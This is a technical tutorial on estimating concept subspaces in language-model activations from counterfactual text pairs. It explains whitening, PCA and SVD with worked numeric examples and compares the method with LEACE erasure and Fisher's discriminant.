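# Estimating a Concept Subspace from Counterfactual Pairs with Whitening and PCA

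## Activations, concepts and counterfactual pairs

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text by computing long lists of numbers, called activations. Researchers in interpretability, who study how such models work inside, often want to know where in the activations a single property of the text appears, such as its language or politeness. One way to find out is to estimate a concept subspace from counterfactual pairs. A researcher writes pairs of texts that differ in the chosen property and as little as possible in anything else. She runs both texts in each pair through the model and subtracts one text's activations from the other's. She then whitens the differences, which means rescaling them by how much the activations ordinarily vary, and uses principal component analysis (PCA) to find the few directions that account for most of the whitened differences.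 Those directions span the concept subspace. She can use it to measure the property in new texts, or to try to change the model's behaviour by altering its activations only along those directions.

If the property is politeness, one pair could be the curt request "Send me the report by Friday." and the polite one "Could you please send me the report by Friday?"

### Activations and the residual stream

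A model first cuts a text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and assigns each token a vector of d numbers. The curt request comes to about seven tokens, counting the full stop. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention component, which brings in information from other token positions, and a feed-forward component, which works on each position separately. Both add their output to the vector already there. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) puts the rule for one token position in a line, where h(ℓ) is the vector after layer ℓ:

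h(ℓ) = h(ℓ − 1) + attention output(ℓ) + feed-forward output(ℓ)

Researchers call this running sum the residual stream because, according to *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025), each layer adds to its input rather than replacing it. An activation, written h, is the vector of d numbers at one layer and one token position for one input. Meta's seven-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 has 32 layers and a d of 4,096, so the curt request produces about 224 activations at the layers' outputs.

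Researchers have to choose which token position's activations to read. *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) explains that in models that generate text, attention at a given position draws only on that position and earlier ones. Only the last position can therefore reflect the whole request, so it is commonly used to compare two texts of different lengths.

### Concepts as directions and subspaces

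Politeness may correspond to a direction, a fixed set of proportions in which many of the 4,096 numbers change together, rather than to a single number. The linear representation hypothesis is the idea that concepts generally correspond to directions. If it holds for politeness, making a request more polite shifts the activation in the same direction whether the request is about a report or a cup of tea.

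Some concepts need more than one direction. If deference and warmth were separate parts of politeness, a model might represent them along two directions, and politeness would then occupy a plane. More generally, a concept can occupy a subspace, which is the set of all linear combinations of k directions. In several models, the days of the week lie on a circle, according to work reviewed in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby et al., 2026), so capturing them takes a plane rather than a single direction.

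Lee and colleagues distinguish a strong version of the hypothesis, that models represent all features as directions, from a weak version, that they represent some features that way. The circular representation of weekdays is evidence against the strong version. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) judges the strong version "almost certainly false" for language models, but allows that directions approximate many concepts well enough to be useful. The weak version cannot be refuted, because any concept that isn't represented as a direction can be treated as an exception. Lee and colleagues therefore want every claim limited to a particular model, location, concept and dataset.

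In an experiment on a model trained on moves of the board game Othello, linear classifiers applied to the activations distinguished black discs from white with only 62 to 75% accuracy, but distinguished the current player's discs from the opponent's with 99% accuracy. The activations had encoded the board, but the experimenters had first looked for the wrong concept. Someone looking for "politeness" could make the same mistake if the model represents something closer to the social distance between writer and reader.

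### What subtraction removes

A counterfactual pair gives one difference vector, δ, here the activation of the polite request minus that of the curt one. Both activations reflect a report, a deadline, the English language and the act of asking for something. Subtraction cancels these shared features to the extent that they contribute equally to both activations. Comparing the average activations of many unpaired polite and curt texts doesn't ensure this cancellation. If the polite texts came mostly from customer service and the curt ones from building sites, the difference would reflect subject matter as well as tone.

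The difference vector also reflects anything else that differs between the two requests. The polite request is about three tokens longer than the curt one and ends in a question mark, and these nuisances can't be distinguished from politeness using a single pair. More pairs help if the nuisances vary, so that some polite versions are longer and others shorter. If every polite version is longer, averaging the difference vectors won't remove the effect of length.

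Even translated pairs have the same problem. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) takes differences between versions of the same mathematics problem in two languages. Translation also changes the wording, the tokenization and possibly the model's representation of the mathematics, so the paper describes the differences as capturing "language-associated variation" rather than pure language.

### Variance, PCA and singular value decomposition

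PCA is the standard tool for finding the directions that many difference vectors share. It is easiest to picture with d = 2, where each vector is a point on graph paper. Suppose a few hundred of these points form a long, thin cloud that tilts upwards to the right.

The variance of a coordinate is its average squared distance from its mean. In this example, it is 5 for the horizontal coordinate and 2 for the vertical one. The covariance is the average product of the two coordinates' deviations from their means. It is positive when the coordinates tend to rise and fall together, as they do in a cloud with this tilt, and here it is 2. The covariance matrix has the variances on its diagonal and the covariance in the other two entries, so its rows are (5, 2) and (2, 2).

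Multiplying a vector by this matrix usually changes the vector's direction. An eigenvector is a vector that the matrix only scales, and its eigenvalue is the scaling factor. Here (2, 1) becomes (12, 6), so its eigenvalue is 6, and the perpendicular vector (1, −2) is unchanged, so its eigenvalue is 1. The eigenvalues of a covariance matrix are also the variances along its eigenvectors. The cloud's long axis therefore points along (2, 1) and accounts for 6 of the 7 units of total variance, or 86%. PCA finds these eigenvectors, ranks them by eigenvalue and keeps the top few, which are called the principal components. Keeping only one here would reduce each point to its position along the long axis.

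Singular value decomposition (SVD) finds the same directions more directly, by factoring a table of numbers into directions and strengths. When the table is the difference matrix D, with one difference vector per row, the directions are the eigenvectors of DᵀD and the squared strengths are the eigenvalues. SVD therefore avoids building DᵀD, a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix with almost 17 million entries.

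PCA ordinarily subtracts the mean and measures the spread around it. If every request's activation shifted by exactly the same vector towards politeness, the difference vectors would have no spread around their mean, so the choice of whether to subtract the mean affects the result. PCA also returns the directions of greatest variation regardless of what causes that variation, so only the construction of the pairs gives any reason to think that those directions concern politeness.

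### Where the method comes from

In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) trace the use of PCA on the internals of language networks to Jeffrey Elman, who in 1991 used it to follow the state of a small recurrent network as it read a sentence word by word.

A well-known early example of the paired version is *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, by Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016). They worked with word embeddings, which give each word one fixed vector whatever the sentence. Theirs had 300 numbers per word and were derived from Google News articles. They took ten pairs, such as she and he, or daughter and son. The difference vectors were not parallel, because the pairs carry different stereotypes, some words have unrelated meanings (one can grandfather a regulation but not grandmother it), and word counts are noisy. Still, when they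 ran PCA on the ten difference vectors, one component explained most of the variance. When they ran it on ten random vectors instead, over 1,000 draws, the variance fell gradually from one component to the next. Ten pairs is a small sample, but this comparison makes chance an unlikely explanation for the dominant component.

Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023), in *Representation Engineering*, extended the idea to the activations of large language models. They put texts into a template that asks about the concept, read the activation at the last token, and applied PCA to differences between activations. The first component is their "reading vector", and its dot product with a new activation scores the concept. Between 5 and 128 texts were typically enough. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, three LLaMA-2 chat models averaged 32% under standard scoring. Choosing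 answers by the reading vector for truthfulness raised the average to between 57 and 61%, depending on which texts were used to compute the vector. Their pairs need not be strictly counterfactual, but they report that PCA on differences can do better when the two texts are similar apart from the concept.

In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) use counterfactual pairs to define a concept as a factor that can change in isolation, as when "king" becomes "queen", or "king" becomes the French "roi". They distinguish three things people mean by a linear representation: the pair differences lie in a common subspace, a linear formula can measure the concept, or adding a vector can change the concept without changing others. They prove links between the three for the model's final layer, using an inner product they introduce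 that is related to whitening. They also acknowledge that prompt pairs that truly meet their definition are hard to find, and they build their directions from pairs of single words instead. A method that starts from whole sentences, like the two requests for a report, has to accept pairs that meet the definition only roughly.

Gaurav Sood combined these ideas in late 2025, in a post titled "Targeted Model Editing" and a paper dated 7 December, *One Concept at a Time* (Sood, 2025). He whitens the differences before PCA in the post but uses plain PCA in the paper. He wrote the paper for social scientists who want to know, for instance, how a more respectful tone changes people's response to an official letter when everything else in the letter stays the same. He splits each activation into a remainder and k concept coordinates, which locate the activation within the subspace. He also proposes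 checks that may lead to the conclusion that no usable subspace exists: whether a few directions explain most of the differences, whether two halves of the pairs yield similar subspaces, whether the coordinates vary with the concept, and whether they also vary with nuisance factors.

Neither the post nor the paper reports an experiment, so Sood's work does not show how often a real concept in a real model would pass his checks or how much whitening improves the result. The evidence has to come from tests of the separate steps and from similar methods. One similar method in current use appears in *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace* (2026). Each pair is one input under two different instructions, such as to answer yes or no and to answer true or false. The method subtracts the mean from the differences and applies SVD, which gives a subspace for the form of the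 answer, with a median of eight directions. The aim there is to discard the subspace and keep the judgment that remains.

### Following, containing and using a concept

A claim to have found "the politeness subspace" can mean several things, and it is easy to treat evidence for one as evidence for another. Separating three questions helps avoid this mistake.

If a subspace tracks politeness, its coordinates should change when politeness changes and stay the same when only something else changes. A subspace that tracked length instead would still separate the two requests for a report, and would fail only on a short polite request.

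*A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models* (Naowarat, Tang and Goldwater, 2026) tests whether an estimated subspace contains all of a concept. The concept was gender, and the activations came from running BERT, an older language model, on short biographies. One subspace was estimated with an ordinary linear classifier and another with LEACE, a method for erasing concepts. Gender could be predicted as well from either subspace as from the full activation. A good deal of gender information remained outside the classifier's subspace, but almost none remained outside the LEACE subspace. A subspace can evidently capture a concept very well even when the model also encodes that concept elsewhere.

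An activation can contain information that doesn't affect the model's output. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a linear classifier recovered the correct answer from the final layer 74% of the time, 37 times chance, on trials where the model had just answered incorrectly. The reverse also happens, as *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports for an image model that counts objects. Replacing certain middle-layer activations flipped the model's answer, although classifiers could recover little about the count from them.

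Evidence that a model uses a representation therefore has to come from intervention. Zou and colleagues treat accurate reading as evidence of correlation only. The interventions they list are stimulating or suppressing the activity, removing it to see what fails, and restoring it after removal to see what recovers. Research presented by MATS, a training programme in AI safety, shows that even a successful edit can mislead, since changing activations within a subspace can produce the expected behaviour by activating a dormant pathway. Such a pathway plays no part in the model's output without the edit.

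## The calculation from pairs to subspace, with a worked example

The calculation needs two sets of activations, both from the same layer and the same kind of token position. One set comes from the counterfactual pairs. The other comes from a large collection of ordinary texts, called the background distribution, and shows how much activations vary when nobody deliberately changes the concept.

For each pair b = 1, …, m, let x_b⁰ be the text with less of the concept, such as the curt request, and x_b¹ the text with more of it. The whitened recipe is as follows.

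1. Run both texts of each pair through the model and subtract their activations: δ_b = h(x_b¹) − h(x_b⁰).
2. Run the background texts through the model and compute the mean μ and covariance matrix Σ of their activations.
3. Whiten each difference vector by multiplying it by Σ^(-1/2).
4. Stack the whitened differences as the rows of an m by d matrix and take its SVD.
5. Keep the k right singular vectors with the largest singular values, as the columns of a d by k matrix V. These are the directions that account for most of the squared length of the whitened differences.
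6. Map them back to the original activation space: E = Σ^(1/2)V. The columns of E span the concept subspace.
7. For any activation h, compute the concept coordinates z = EᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ).

Σ^(1/2) is the symmetric matrix that gives Σ when multiplied by itself, and Σ^(-1/2) is its inverse. A program computes both by keeping the eigenvectors of Σ and replacing each eigenvalue with its square root for Σ^(1/2), or with one over its square root for Σ^(-1/2). Multiplying by Σ^(-1/2) shrinks directions in which ordinary activations vary widely and stretches directions in which they hardly vary, so the ordinary activations end up with variance 1 in every direction.

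Whitening a single activation h also involves subtracting the mean μ, which gives Σ^(-1/2)(h − μ). The mean cancels in the difference between the two members of a pair, so step 3 leaves it out, but it sets the zero point in step 7. Substituting E = Σ^(1/2)V in step 7 gives z = VᵀΣ^(-1/2)(h − μ), the coordinates of the whitened activation along the directions kept. Each coordinate has variance 1 over the background, so a coordinate of 2 means the text is two standard deviations from the background average along that direction.

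In pseudocode, with one activation per row:

```
# H1, H0: m × d activations of the two texts in each pair
# B:      n × d background activations
mu       = mean of the rows of B
Sigma    = transpose(B - mu) @ (B - mu) / n
lam, Q   = eigendecomposition(Sigma)
half     = Q @ diag(sqrt(lam))     @ transpose(Q)
half_inv = Q @ diag(1 / sqrt(lam)) @ transpose(Q)

D        = H1 - H0
U, S, Vt = svd(D @ half_inv)       # singular values in falling order
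V        = transpose(first k rows of Vt)

E        = half @ V                # writing directions, d × k
R        = half_inv @ V            # reading vectors,    d × k
z(h)     = transpose(R) @ (h - mu)
P        = E @ transpose(R)        # projection onto the concept subspace
```

SVD leaves the sign of each direction arbitrary, so a high coordinate might mean a rude text. A researcher can fix this by flipping any column of V on which the average whitened difference has a negative score. The number of directions can't exceed the number of pairs, so 200 pairs can yield at most 200 directions, however large d is. Σ has an inverse only if the background contains more than d activations, which for LLaMA-2 means more than 4,096. Even then, a researcher usually has to stabilise the estimate of Σ before inverting it.

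If Σ were the identity matrix, whitening would change nothing, and E and R would both equal V. Sood's paper uses this version, without subtracting the mean difference before PCA, and its remainder is perpendicular to the concept subspace.

### The ratio that the calculation maximises

Suppose a researcher wants a single vector u whose dot product with an activation measures politeness. Within pair b, the score changes by uᵀδ_b. Large changes are desirable, but multiplying u by ten makes every change ten times larger without making the measurement any better. A fairer test divides the average squared change within pairs by the variance of the same score over ordinary texts:

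r(u) = (uᵀMu) / (uᵀΣu), where M = (δ₁δ₁ᵀ + … + δ_mδ_mᵀ) / m

The seven steps find the u that maximises this ratio. To see why, write u = Σ^(-1/2)v. The denominator becomes vᵀv, and the ratio becomes

r = (vᵀ Σ^(-1/2)MΣ^(-1/2) v) / (vᵀv)

This is uncentred PCA on the whitened differences. The ratio is largest when v is the top eigenvector of the matrix in the middle, which is also the first right singular vector from step 4. The maximum ratio is the first singular value squared, divided by m.

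Setting the derivative of r(u) to zero gives the same answer in the original space:

Mu = λΣu

This is a generalised eigenvalue problem, with Σ in place of the identity matrix of an ordinary one. Each λ is the ratio r for its own u. It is useful to compare r with 2, its value for every u when the two texts in each pair are drawn independently from the background, because the average δδᵀ is then 2Σ. Well-matched pairs should have ratios far below 2 in most directions, since the two requests for a report share nearly everything. The ratio should come closest to 2, or exceed it, in the directions where the concept lies.

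For k directions, the calculation maximises the sum of the k ratios while requiring the k scores to be uncorrelated over the background. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) set out this version in *CofactVLA* for a robot controller that tends to ignore its written instructions. They compare its activations with and without the instruction to find a nuisance subspace, which they delete. Only the algebra applies here, because the system they built uses the eigenvectors of the difference between two covariance matrices, without whitening.

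Doubling the scale of one of the 4,096 numbers would make plain PCA give that number more weight, and could change the subspace it returns. In the ratio, the doubling affects M and Σ alike and cancels out, so every text keeps the same concept coordinates. Any other invertible linear change of the activation space also leaves these coordinates unchanged.

### A nuisance that varies widely

Take activations of only two numbers. The first rises with the length of a text and has a standard deviation of 5 over the background. The second rises with politeness and has a standard deviation of 1. The two are uncorrelated, so Σ has 25 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. A researcher writes four pairs, and in each the polite version is one unit more polite. Two of the polite versions come out longer and two come out shorter:

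δ = (3, 1), (−3, 1), (3, 1), (−3, 1)

Averaging δδᵀ gives M, with 9 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Plain uncentred PCA ranks axes by squared length, so it puts the first axis top, with 9 of the 10 units, or 90%.

Whitening divides the first coordinate by 5 and leaves the second unchanged, so the differences become (0.6, 1) and (−0.6, 1). The average squares are now 0.36 and 1. The second axis, politeness, now ranks first with 1/1.36, or about 74%, of the total, so the researcher has found the intended concept. The length changes were large in absolute terms but only 0.6 of a standard deviation in ordinary texts, whereas the politeness changes were a full standard deviation.

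Whitening helps when the concept changes more than the nuisance relative to their ordinary spreads, and carelessly written pairs can easily fail this condition. If the polite versions had been longer or shorter by 6 units, the whitened squares would have been 1.44 for length and 1 for politeness, and PCA would again have picked length. Whitening also was not necessary in this example, because the four differences average to (0, 1) and the plain mean difference would have found politeness.

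Schouten and Bloem (2025) describe a similar case in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*. They looked for a direction that separates true statements from false ones in the sixteenth layer of LLaMA-2 7B. Each pair consisted of an affirmation and a denial of the same claim. The affirmation was true in some pairs and false in others, so the truth component of the differences changed sign from pair to pair and would tend to cancel in an average. PCA and the ratio both square the scores, so the sign doesn't affect them.

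They compared the first component of plain PCA with the direction that maximises the ratio, using activations at the final full stop of each text. The two differed starkly on three of the nine datasets.

| Dataset | First component of plain PCA | Best direction by the ratio | Best of the first five plain components |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 56% | 94% | 94% (fourth) |
| Cities | 51% | 99% | 97% (second) |
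| Amazon reviews | 53% | 93% | 92% (second) |

Plain PCA found the truth direction in all three but ranked it too low. Schouten and Bloem think the top-ranked component was probably a direction with high variance overall, like length in the example.

This only partly tests the full recipe, for two reasons. First, they computed the denominator of their ratio from the activations of the pairs themselves, not from a separate background. Second, subtracting the ordinary variation instead of dividing by it scored 93%, 99% and 93% on the same three datasets, so the gain came from comparing the differences with ordinary variation, and whitening is one way of doing that. The gain was also absent one position earlier, at the token that gave the answer. There, the plain and ratio methods agreed to within a point on six datasets, and on a seventh plain PCA scored 77% against 73% for the ratio method.

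### Reading vectors and writing directions

In the length example, the direction in which politeness moved activations was also the best direction for measuring it, but only because of the numbers used. The two directions differ when coordinates are correlated over the background.

Suppose now that the first number rises when a text concerns business. The second is half the first plus a separate part that depends on politeness. Let the background mean be zero and the covariance matrix be

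Σ = [[2, 1], [1, 1]]

(the inner brackets are the rows). Making a request more polite leaves the business part alone and adds 1 to the second number, so every difference vector is (0, 1). The matrices needed for whitening are

Σ^(1/2) = [[3, 1], [1, 2]] / √5 and Σ^(-1/2) = [[2, −1], [−1, 3]] / √5

Whitening turns (0, 1) into (−1, 3)/√5. All the whitened differences are identical, so the only direction to keep is that vector scaled to length one, v = (−1, 3)/√10. Mapping it in the two possible ways gives

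E = Σ^(1/2)v = (0, 1)/√2

u = Σ^(-1/2)v = (−1, 2)/√2

The writing direction E points along (0, 1), the direction in which politeness moves activations. The reading vector u points along (−1, 2), about 27 degrees from E. Scoring a text with u means taking the second number and subtracting half the first, which removes the part of the second number that comes from business. A text that becomes more businesslike but no more polite moves along (2, 1), which is perpendicular to u, so its score doesn't change. Scoring texts with u gives a ratio of 2, compared with 1 for (0, 1).

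The general relation is E = ΣR, where the columns of R are the reading vectors. The eigenvalue equation adds a detail about where the writing directions come from. For one reading vector u with ratio λ, the matching writing direction is

e = Σu = Mu/λ = [(uᵀδ₁)δ₁ + … + (uᵀδ_m)δ_m] / (mλ)

So a writing direction is always a weighted sum of differences that the model produced, with the most weight on the highest-scoring pairs. A reading vector can lie outside the span of those differences. It also depends on background variation, because it partly serves to cancel that variation.

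*Learning how to explain neural networks* (2017) made this point about the weights of a linear model. It calls the weight vector the "filter" and uses "pattern" for the direction in which the data change. If the data contain a structured distraction, it largely determines where the filter points. *Navigating Neural Space* (2022) applies the distinction to concept directions inside neural networks. It estimates the pattern by regressing each number in the activation on the concept label. With a two-valued label, the result is the difference between the two class means.

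Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, measured the angle between the reading vector and the writing direction in language models. They copied activations from a model's step-by-step reasoning into a run where it had to answer the same question immediately, and labelled each activation by whether the answer was correct. They then trained 150 linear classifiers to predict the label, across 25 tasks, three layers and two models. They used each classifier's weights as the reading vector, and multiplied them by the covariance of the activations to get the writing direction. The median cosine between the two was 0.30 for LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.23 for Qwen 2.5 7B, which is more than 70 degrees apart. The writing direction and the difference between class means had a median cosine of 0.99, though this agreement is partly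 built in, since it follows from algebra for the simplest linear classifiers. The same algebra doesn't explain the wide angle, or why the writing directions were more stable across subsets of questions. When they retrained each classifier on different subsets, the least similar pair of writing directions had a median cosine of 0.99, against 0.82 to 0.84 for the weight vectors.

No amount of background data can show whether a correlation comes from how the model stores concepts or from how people write. In the business example, the covariance matrix would be the same if the second number were politeness itself and business letters tended to be more polite. A reading vector of (−1, 2) would then measure politeness relative to what is usual for the amount of business in the text, so the more businesslike of two equally polite texts would score lower. Whitening removes background correlations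 whatever their source. Pairs that change business and hold politeness fixed would distinguish the two cases.

Schouten and Bloem also separate the vector that classifies activations from the one that translates an activation into its counterpart. They set up an eigenvalue problem for each and were disappointed to get the same vectors from both. In this report's terms, both problems return reading vectors. Multiplying a reading vector by the covariance matrix would give the translation direction, at least in the ideal case where all the differences are parallel.

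### Why an edit should use the writing direction

Even if (−1, 2) is the best measure of politeness, pushing activations along it would also make the text less businesslike. EleutherAI, the research group behind LEACE, gives a more general reason against doing this in a post on the difference between class means.

Suppose a later part of the model reads the concept with a linear score βᵀh, where β is unknown. Assume only that, with a suitable scale and offset, the score predicts the concept label better than a constant guess. Common loss functions are convex, so replacing each activation with its class mean cannot increase a linear predictor's expected loss. If β gave the polite class an average score no higher than the curt class's, a constant guess would do at least as well, contrary to the assumption. So β has a positive dot product with the mean difference, and adding the mean difference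 to an activation raises the score. No other direction is guaranteed to do so. In the business example, if a later layer reads with β = (3, 1), adding (0, 1) raises its score by 1, whereas adding (−1, 2) lowers it by 1.

The writing direction is the safe choice when β is unknown, but EleutherAI also states that if β is known, the most efficient push is along β itself. The theorem covers a linear reader, and the layers above an edit are not linear, so it supports the writing direction only as a sensible default.

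Experiments in *When a Conceptor Complement Becomes Gain* (2026) fit the theory. They tried to reduce the expression of various targets in three Qwen and Llama models, and scored each edit by how far the target's expression fell, weighted by how coherent the text remained. Replacing the raw mean difference with Fisher's discriminant, a reading vector described below, improved the score in only 2 of 21 settings, even with vector lengths matched. The experimenters did not multiply the discriminant back by a covariance matrix, so the result is evidence against steering with reading vectors, but little evidence for or against whitening itself.

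### Erasing a concept

The matrix that picks out the part of an activation inside the concept subspace is

P = ERᵀ = EEᵀΣ⁻¹

For the business example this gives

P = ½ [[0, 0], [0, 1]] × [[1, −1], [−1, 2]] = [[0, 0], [−0.5, 1]]

A projection must leave its own output unchanged, so P² should equal P. The first row of P² is zero, and the second is −0.5 times (0, 0) plus 1 times (−0.5, 1), which is (−0.5, 1) again. In general, P² = E(RᵀE)Rᵀ, and RᵀE = VᵀV is the identity matrix, so P² = ERᵀ = P.

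P is an oblique projection: it moves activations onto the subspace along directions that are not at right angles to it. To erase the concept, a researcher applies the opposite matrix, I − P, to h − μ and adds μ back. Here

I − P = [[1, 0], [0.5, 0]]

so the activation (h₁, h₂) becomes (h₁, 0.5h₁). The second number doesn't vanish. The best linear prediction of it from the first replaces it, since the covariance of 1 divided by the variance of 2 is 0.5. An orthogonal projection along (0, 1) would have set it to zero.

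For a text with activation (2, 3), oblique erasure returns (2, 1), where 1 is the average second number among equally businesslike background texts. Orthogonal erasure returns (2, 0), which is less polite than usual for such a text. Over the whole background, oblique erasure moves activations by a mean squared distance of 0.5, and orthogonal erasure moves them by 1.

The same holds for any Σ and any k. The concept coordinates z are uncorrelated with variance 1, and the covariance between h and z is E, so Ez is the least-squares prediction of h − μ from z. Erasure subtracts that prediction, and the remainder is uncorrelated with z over the background.

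### LEACE as a special case

*LEACE* (least-squares concept erasure, 2023) derives the same kind of formula from labelled texts instead of pairs. It aims to edit activations so that no linear classifier can predict the label better than a constant guess, for any convex loss. This property is called linear guardedness, and *LEACE* proves that it holds exactly when every class has the same mean activation. One direction of the proof uses the replacement argument from the previous section. If the class means are equal, replacing each activation with its class mean makes the classes indistinguishable.

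Many edits equalise the class means. LEACE is the one that changes the activations least, in mean squared distance, and the paper proves that the same edit is the smallest whichever inner product defines the distance. With μ and Σ now computed from the labelled texts, and y for the label, the formula is

LEACE(h) = h − Σ^(1/2) Q Σ^(-1/2) (h − μ)

where Q is the orthogonal projection onto the columns of Σ^(-1/2)Cov(h, y). The erasure formula from the pairs has exactly this form, with VVᵀ in place of Q. The two agree when V spans the same whitened directions as Q.

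For a concept with two values, write p for the share of texts that have the concept and Δ for the difference between the class means. Then

Cov(h, y) = p(1 − p)Δ

This is a multiple of Δ, so Q projects onto the single direction Σ^(-1/2)Δ. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, point out that LEACE therefore removes at most one whitened direction for a two-valued concept. Scaling that direction to length one and substituting it for V gives

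P = ΔΔᵀΣ⁻¹ / (ΔᵀΣ⁻¹Δ)

So the pair method reproduces LEACE if the concept has two values, k is 1, the direction kept is the class-mean difference, and μ and Σ come from the labelled texts.

*LEACE* gives an example in an appendix that meets all of these conditions, although it doesn't describe the example in terms of pairs. There are four activations, (1, 2) and (−1, 0) with the concept and (1, 0) and (−1, −2) without it. They form two perfect counterfactual pairs, each with the difference (0, 2). The covariance matrix is [[1, 1], [1, 2]], the reading vector is proportional to (−1, 1), and I − P is [[1, 0], [1, 0]], which matches the paper's answer. The second number alone doesn't determine the label, because it is zero for one activation with the concept and one without it. Subtracting the first number from the second, as the reading vector does, recovers the label for all four activations.

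With real pairs, the conditions can fail separately, with different consequences. If all the pairs go into the labelled data, Δ is the average of the difference vectors, but the first principal component may point in a different direction. If three of the four polite versions in the length example came out longer, the differences would be (3, 1) three times and (−3, 1) once. Their whitened average would be (0.3, 1), but the first component of the whitened differences would lie roughly along (0.4, 1). Erasing that component would leave about 9% of the whitened gap between the class means, which a linear classifier could use.

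Keeping more directions can close the gap between the class means, because erasure removes everything within the concept subspace, including Δ if it lies there. The edit is then larger than the one LEACE would make. The labels determine how many directions LEACE removes. In one of the paper's experiments, with 18 parts of speech, it removed 17 directions.

Estimating Σ from a different background preserves guardedness as long as Δ stays inside the subspace, because whether an edit equalises the class means depends only on which directions it sends to zero. Even an orthogonal projection that removes Δ achieves guardedness. However, Σ affects what the edit leaves behind, so LEACE's guarantee of the smallest change no longer holds with a generic background.

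He and colleagues note that the guarantee holds on the texts used to fit the eraser but doesn't automatically carry over to new ones, and that nonlinear classifiers may still detect the concept. The guarantee also concerns averages over the whole dataset. If polite texts are mostly business texts, polite and curt texts can have equal means overall and still differ clearly within business correspondence.

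### The link to Fisher's discriminant

Fisher's linear discriminant is a much older way to separate two classes. It chooses the score with the largest ratio of variance between the classes to variance within them, and the answer is proportional to Σ_w⁻¹Δ, where Σ_w is the covariance within each class, averaged over the classes. The reading vector that goes with LEACE is proportional to Σ⁻¹Δ, where Σ also includes the variation between the classes:

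Σ = Σ_w + p(1 − p)ΔΔᵀ

The vectors Σ⁻¹Δ and Σ_w⁻¹Δ point the same way. If u = Σ⁻¹Δ, multiplying the equation above by u gives Δ on the left and Σ_w u plus a multiple of Δ on the right. So Σ_w u is a multiple of Δ, and u is a multiple of Σ_w⁻¹Δ. For a two-valued concept, LEACE in effect measures the concept with Fisher's discriminant and subtracts it along the difference between the class means.

When the covariance comes from generic background texts, the reading vector has the same form as Fisher's discriminant but a slightly different objective. It is chosen to give a score that changes a lot within pairs but varies little over ordinary texts, which may vary in ways that the labelled texts don't.

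With more than two classes, the discriminant becomes a set of eigenvectors of Σ_w⁻¹Σ_b, where Σ_b is the covariance of the class means. The pair method uses M in place of Σ_b and the background covariance in place of Σ_w. Published subspaces may not be directly comparable, because their definitions can differ. Naowarat and colleagues define the subspace for discriminant analysis as the span of those eigenvectors, which are reading vectors. They define the LEACE subspace as the set of outputs of an oblique projection like P, which the writing directions span. In the business example, the first definition would give the line through (−1, 2) and the second the line through (0, 1), for the same concept in the same activations.

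## Building the pairs and choosing where to read activations

What the subspace contains depends on how a researcher writes the pairs, and on which of the model's many activations she subtracts.

### Ways to make a pair

| Way of making pairs | What stays the same | What can change along with the concept |
|---|---|---|
| Swapping single words (king, queen) | Any surrounding text | Other meanings of the word, its frequency, capital letters |
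| Filling a slot in a template | All wording outside the slot | The effect of the filler words, which recur in every pair |
| Editing by hand | Subject and facts, if the editor is careful | Length, hedging, the editor's habits |
| Rewriting by a language model | Whatever the instructions specify, if the model follows them | Added details, stock phrases |
| Translating | Roughly the meaning | Wording, tokenization |
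| Varying one token across a family of texts, such as one digit in a sum | Everything else, including length | Anything associated with a particular token |

Single-word pairs are the easiest to control, but even they often change more than one thing. *I Predict Therefore I Am* (Liu, Gong and colleagues, 2025) uses 2,024 word pairs for 27 concepts, taken from Park and colleagues. Each concept has between 4 pairs (pronouns and their possessives) and 228 pairs (German words and their Spanish translations). The French–German pair "ami" and "Freund" also changes lower case to upper case, which is another of the 27 concepts, because German capitalises nouns.

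Templates extend this control to whole prompts. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) uses about 50 pairs per behaviour. Both members of a pair come from the same prompt in the same template, but one expresses the behaviour and the other suppresses it.

Sood also suggests editing by hand, but warns that edits meant to strengthen a concept may consistently add length or hedging ("Could you please" adds both). He also suggests generating pairs by cautiously altering a model's activations, though this risks circularity because the pairs would reflect any error in the direction used to make them.

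Language models can write pairs in bulk if given strict instructions. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) prompts a model for an answer that clearly shows a concept, then for an opposite answer that keeps the same structure, length and context and changes as few words as possible. In its examples, the opposite of empathy is clinical detachment and the opposite of pride is insecurity. Such pairs capture the difference between two attitudes, which may not be the same as the difference between empathy and its absence.

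*A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) is stricter. For questions that test for social bias, its instructions allow edits only to the clause that states the concept and forbid adding new facts about the people. In one example, "Person 1 is Asian and Person 2 is Black" becomes "Person 1 is Black and Person 2 is Asian." The swap keeps the statement's vocabulary and length the same and changes only which person is described as Asian and which as Black.

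A model may not follow its instructions, so the pairs need filtering. *AutoLexSteer* (2026) starts with 500 generated pairs of word lists for each contrast, such as "bank" against "treasury", and keeps about 130. It drops lists containing a near-synonym that gives the answer away, pairs whose lists differ in length by more than two tokens, and near-duplicates. It also drops pairs that a linear classifier separates with a score below 0.70, where 0.5 is chance. This last filter needs care because a classifier can separate two lists by an irrelevant difference as easily as by the concept. And because the filter removes poorly separated pairs, good separation among the rest isn't evidence that the model represents the concept.

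Careful editing isn't enough for some concepts. *Concept Algebra for (Score-Based) Text-Controlled Generative Models* (Wang, Gui and colleagues, 2023) estimated concept subspaces in text-to-image models. Its method requires prompts that differ in the concept but keep the distribution of everything else the same. "A man" and "a woman" can each produce pictures in many settings, as long as the mix of settings doesn't change. The method failed for sex across deer and humans. Male deer have antlers and men don't, so the change from female to male differs between the species. Pooling deer pairs with human pairs would average two different changes.

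### Incidental and systematic nuisances

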